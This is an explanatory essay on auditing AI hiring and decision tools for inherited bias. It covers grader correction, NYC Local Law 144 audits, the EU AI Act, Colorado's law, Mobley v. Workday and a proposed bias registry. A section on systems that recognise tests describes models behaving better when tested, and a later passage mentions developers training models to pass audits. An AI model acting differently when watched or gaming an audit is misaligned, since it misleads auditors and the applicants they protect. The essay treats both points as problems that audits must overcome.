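Repeated tests produce thousands of answers, so auditors often use another model to grade them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* also uses AI agents to write matched résumés and flag possible bias. The agents are meant to reduce cost, since an auditor would otherwise need dozens of résumés for each type of job and have to repeat the test whenever developers retrained the system.

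A model used to grade another system will tend to approve of a flawed practice that both have learned. Graders can have other biases too. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites research in which models gave their own writing higher marks than other models' texts that people judged equally good.

Auditors can correct for an imperfect grader if they know how often it is wrong. They first give it answers that they already know to be flawed or sound. If it flags 30% of the flawed answers and 5% of the sound ones, then:

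true rate = (flagged rate − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05)

If the grader flags 10% of a system's answers, the formula gives a true rate of 20%. If the grader fully shares the flaw, it flags flawed and sound answers equally often, so the formula's denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

The known answers must come from a source that doesn't share the flaw, such as later outcomes or corrected guidelines. It's often better to use a test that doesn't need a grader, such as a paired test that counts interviews or a test that runs code to see whether it fails.

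### When a system recognises a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it does in ordinary work. This could explain why the models Karvonen and Marks studied looked fair on simple prompts like those in published bias tests and unfair on realistic ones, but the researchers didn't show that the models had identified the simple prompts as tests. The realistic prompts also contained warnings against discrimination, which would be an obvious clue to a test, and the models were still biased. The extra details in those prompts may instead have changed how the models judged the candidates.

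A model can also do well on a test without recognising it as a test, if its developers trained it on similar examples, such as matched résumés.

Auditors can reduce both problems by building pairs from real documents and sending them through the same channel as ordinary work. They can also write new cases for each audit and keep them private. Finally, they can compare the test results with records of the system's real decisions. If the gap between two groups is much larger in the records than in the test, the test may be missing something, although real applicants also differ in their qualifications.

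### Choosing a test

The table gives the cheapest test that is likely to find each kind of inherited error:

| Inherited error | Example | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Treating groups differently | Fewer interviews for applicants with Black names | Paired test with realistic prompts |
| A prejudice that the system doesn't state openly | Pairing unpleasant words with one group | Indirect test of association |
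| A mistake that the field has corrected | Using the old kidney formula | Test on known mistakes and their fixes |
| Copying flaws from source documents | Leaving out a safeguard because nearby code lacks it | Paired test with flawed and sound documents |
| Predicting the wrong thing | Using past spending to measure illness | Outcome test |
| Overlooking the same people as past decision-makers | Missing a disease in patients whom doctors rarely test | Outcome test on a random sample of those people, or a comparison of strict and lenient decision-makers |
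| An error that reviewers tend to approve | Recommending a dose that was standard when they trained | Seeded-error test |
| A habit that nobody in the field questions | Following a clinic's outdated rule of thumb | Blind review by outsiders |

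## Do legally required audits catch inherited errors?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to test their systems for inherited errors. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used.

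A system that copies past human decisions will match them, so an audit needs something else to compare it with. Local Law 144 audits compare groups of applicants, by race, by sex and by the two combined. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool accepts 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

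### What the impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio, like a paired test, can reveal a prejudice that every recruiter shares, but it doesn't show whether the people a tool selects are good at the job.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job that 400 of each would do well. Recruiters have favoured people who worked for a famous company, which in this example has nothing to do with performance. A tool trained on their decisions accepts the 400 men and 400 women with a famous company on their CVs. The impact ratio is 1 because the tool accepts men and women at the same rate. But only 160 of the 400 accepted in each group would do the job well, no more than the employer could expect from choosing at random.

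A tool can also get a low ratio for reasons other than bias. If a nursing job requires a licence, and 40% of one group's applicants have one but only 30% of another's, a tool that accepts every licensed applicant and no one else has a ratio of 0.75. A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. If a fair tool accepts half of all applicants, this will happen to a group of 20 about 13% of the time.

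Many tools give applicants a score instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

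### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

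Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a low ratio could help applicants sue for discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, but only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8.

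Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. The share can be this high even if only 2.3% of ratios are low, because an audit report contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports had about 30 each. If low ratios occur at random at that rate, about half of such reports will include at least one.

None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the low ratios, a non-white group had a selection rate less than four-fifths of the white group's, as we would expect from a tool that copied past discrimination. The rest showed no clear pattern.

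The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool accepts 40% of men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it accepted 36 of 120 women, and the ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in this kind of worst case. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

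Some audits contained almost no information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, and some auditors used a random number function to invent applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so the ratio will tend to be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

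Auditors can also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose the omission in the report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to a tool or what evidence to collect.

### Enforcement since 2025

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. N'dure writes on a vendor's blog that three quarters of test calls about hiring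 tools to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells the audits that the law requires. Little has visibly changed since. In August 2026, a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the December review as the main news about the law. The city has passed one related law this year, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders research into how automated tools affect employees.

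Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure only impact ratios. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to tell people when they use AI, but it doesn't require an audit.

### Data and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how developers build a system. It classes most hiring tools as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must keep track of where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is supposed to measure. The provider must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

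A rule like this might have exposed the flaw in the hospital algorithm, because its developers would have had to state that they were treating spending as a measure of need. But Article 10 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test such an assumption against patients' later health. Data that is free of errors can still record bad decisions, such as a recruiter rejecting an applicant for a poor reason.

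Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify the reference answers for measuring it. A provider could report 100% accuracy for a tool that perfectly predicted recruiters' decisions, even if those decisions were flawed. The Act allows providers to compare a tool's outputs with something other than past human decisions, but they can probably comply without doing so.

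Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This rule would apply to a hiring tool that updates itself using decisions it has influenced. It would apply less clearly to a new tool that a developer trains on an employer's past hiring decisions, even if a biased AI helped recruiters make them. Article 10 may fill some of this gap, because it requires providers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

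The Act lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could reduce the missing-data problem seen in New York. But providers of hiring tools can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools and similar systems until December 2027 at the latest.

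### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered AI used for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, among other things. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes.

As passed, the law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year. People could appeal a decision that went against them, and a human would review it where that was technically feasible. But a reviewer who judged applicants by the same standards as the system would often confirm its decision. The law didn't require companies to compare decisions with what happened later.

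### What a lawsuit can uncover

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence it would not otherwise publish. The best-known case about AI hiring is Mobley v. Workday, which began in 2023. Workday sells hiring software, and Derek Mobley says that employers using it rejected all of his more than 100 applications. The case now includes claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

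One allegation describes an inherited error. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) summarises the claim that a Workday tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Mobley also alleges that the tool's algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. Workday replied that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI.

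The 2025 order allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in work history. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools assess only qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

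On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to stop other applicants from suing as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate.

The case has already produced details that a Local Law 144 audit doesn't have to include. Workday had to explain that one tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". In its November filings, Workday also said that 112 employers had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not.

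Workday argues that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join such a case have usually been turned down and would report rejections either way. Comparing older applicants' chances before and after an employer switched a feature on would be more useful. But lawsuits can lack the same data that audits do. Workday says that the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

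A trial could go further than comparing groups. Under US law on race and sex discrimination, if applicants prove that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, the defendant generally has to show that the practice is related to the job. One way is to compare the scores of the people hired with their later job performance. This checks the scores against outcomes, but imperfectly, because managers who rate performance may share the recruiters' preferences and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Age claims are easier to defend against, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

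Few cases get that far. Applicants often don't know that software scored them, and a discrimination claim must involve a group that the law protects. The applicants who lost out because they had never worked for a famous company would have no claim.

### A public registry of model biases

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji propose a broader system of audits in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. Independent auditors would run a shared set of tests on each language model, including indirect tests for prejudice. A public registry would record the results, so anyone could see whether a developer's newer models were better or worse. The tests would cover many kinds of bias and many uses, including college admissions, medical diagnosis and legal decisions.

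The researchers also want the results to have consequences. Regulators could refuse to allow a new model that is more biased than earlier ones, keep heavily biased models out of high-stakes work, or tax developers according to how biased their models are. Developers would share legal liability with the companies that use their models. Lehr owns part of a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning systems, although, according to the paper, the company isn't expected to profit from the paper's publication.

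Auditors would get access to checkpoints from successive stages of training. They could use these to test whether a bias was already there after pretraining or appeared later, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial models. Developers would also have to keep old models available and disclose their data sources.

One objection is cost. Testing realistic decisions can take thousands of cases for a single type of job, and the registry would need such tests for every use it covers, and again for each new model. Small developers would find this harder to afford than large ones.

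Developers could also train their models to pass the audit. Gerchick and colleagues mention "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that give better-looking results, much as researchers p-hack. The registry could keep its current questions secret and publish them once it has replaced them, but until then outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

Choosing what to measure may be the hardest problem. A tax based on word pairings would have penalised the larger models that Bai and colleagues tested, while one based on decisions would not have. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat a model that favours the group its predecessor disadvantaged, as some hiring models now do.

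The proposed tests mostly don't use past human decisions as the correct answers, so they could find prejudices that a whole profession shares. To catch errors that affect everyone equally, such as an outdated dose, the registry would also have to record how often models follow practices that a field has abandoned. Someone would have to keep the list of those practices up to date.
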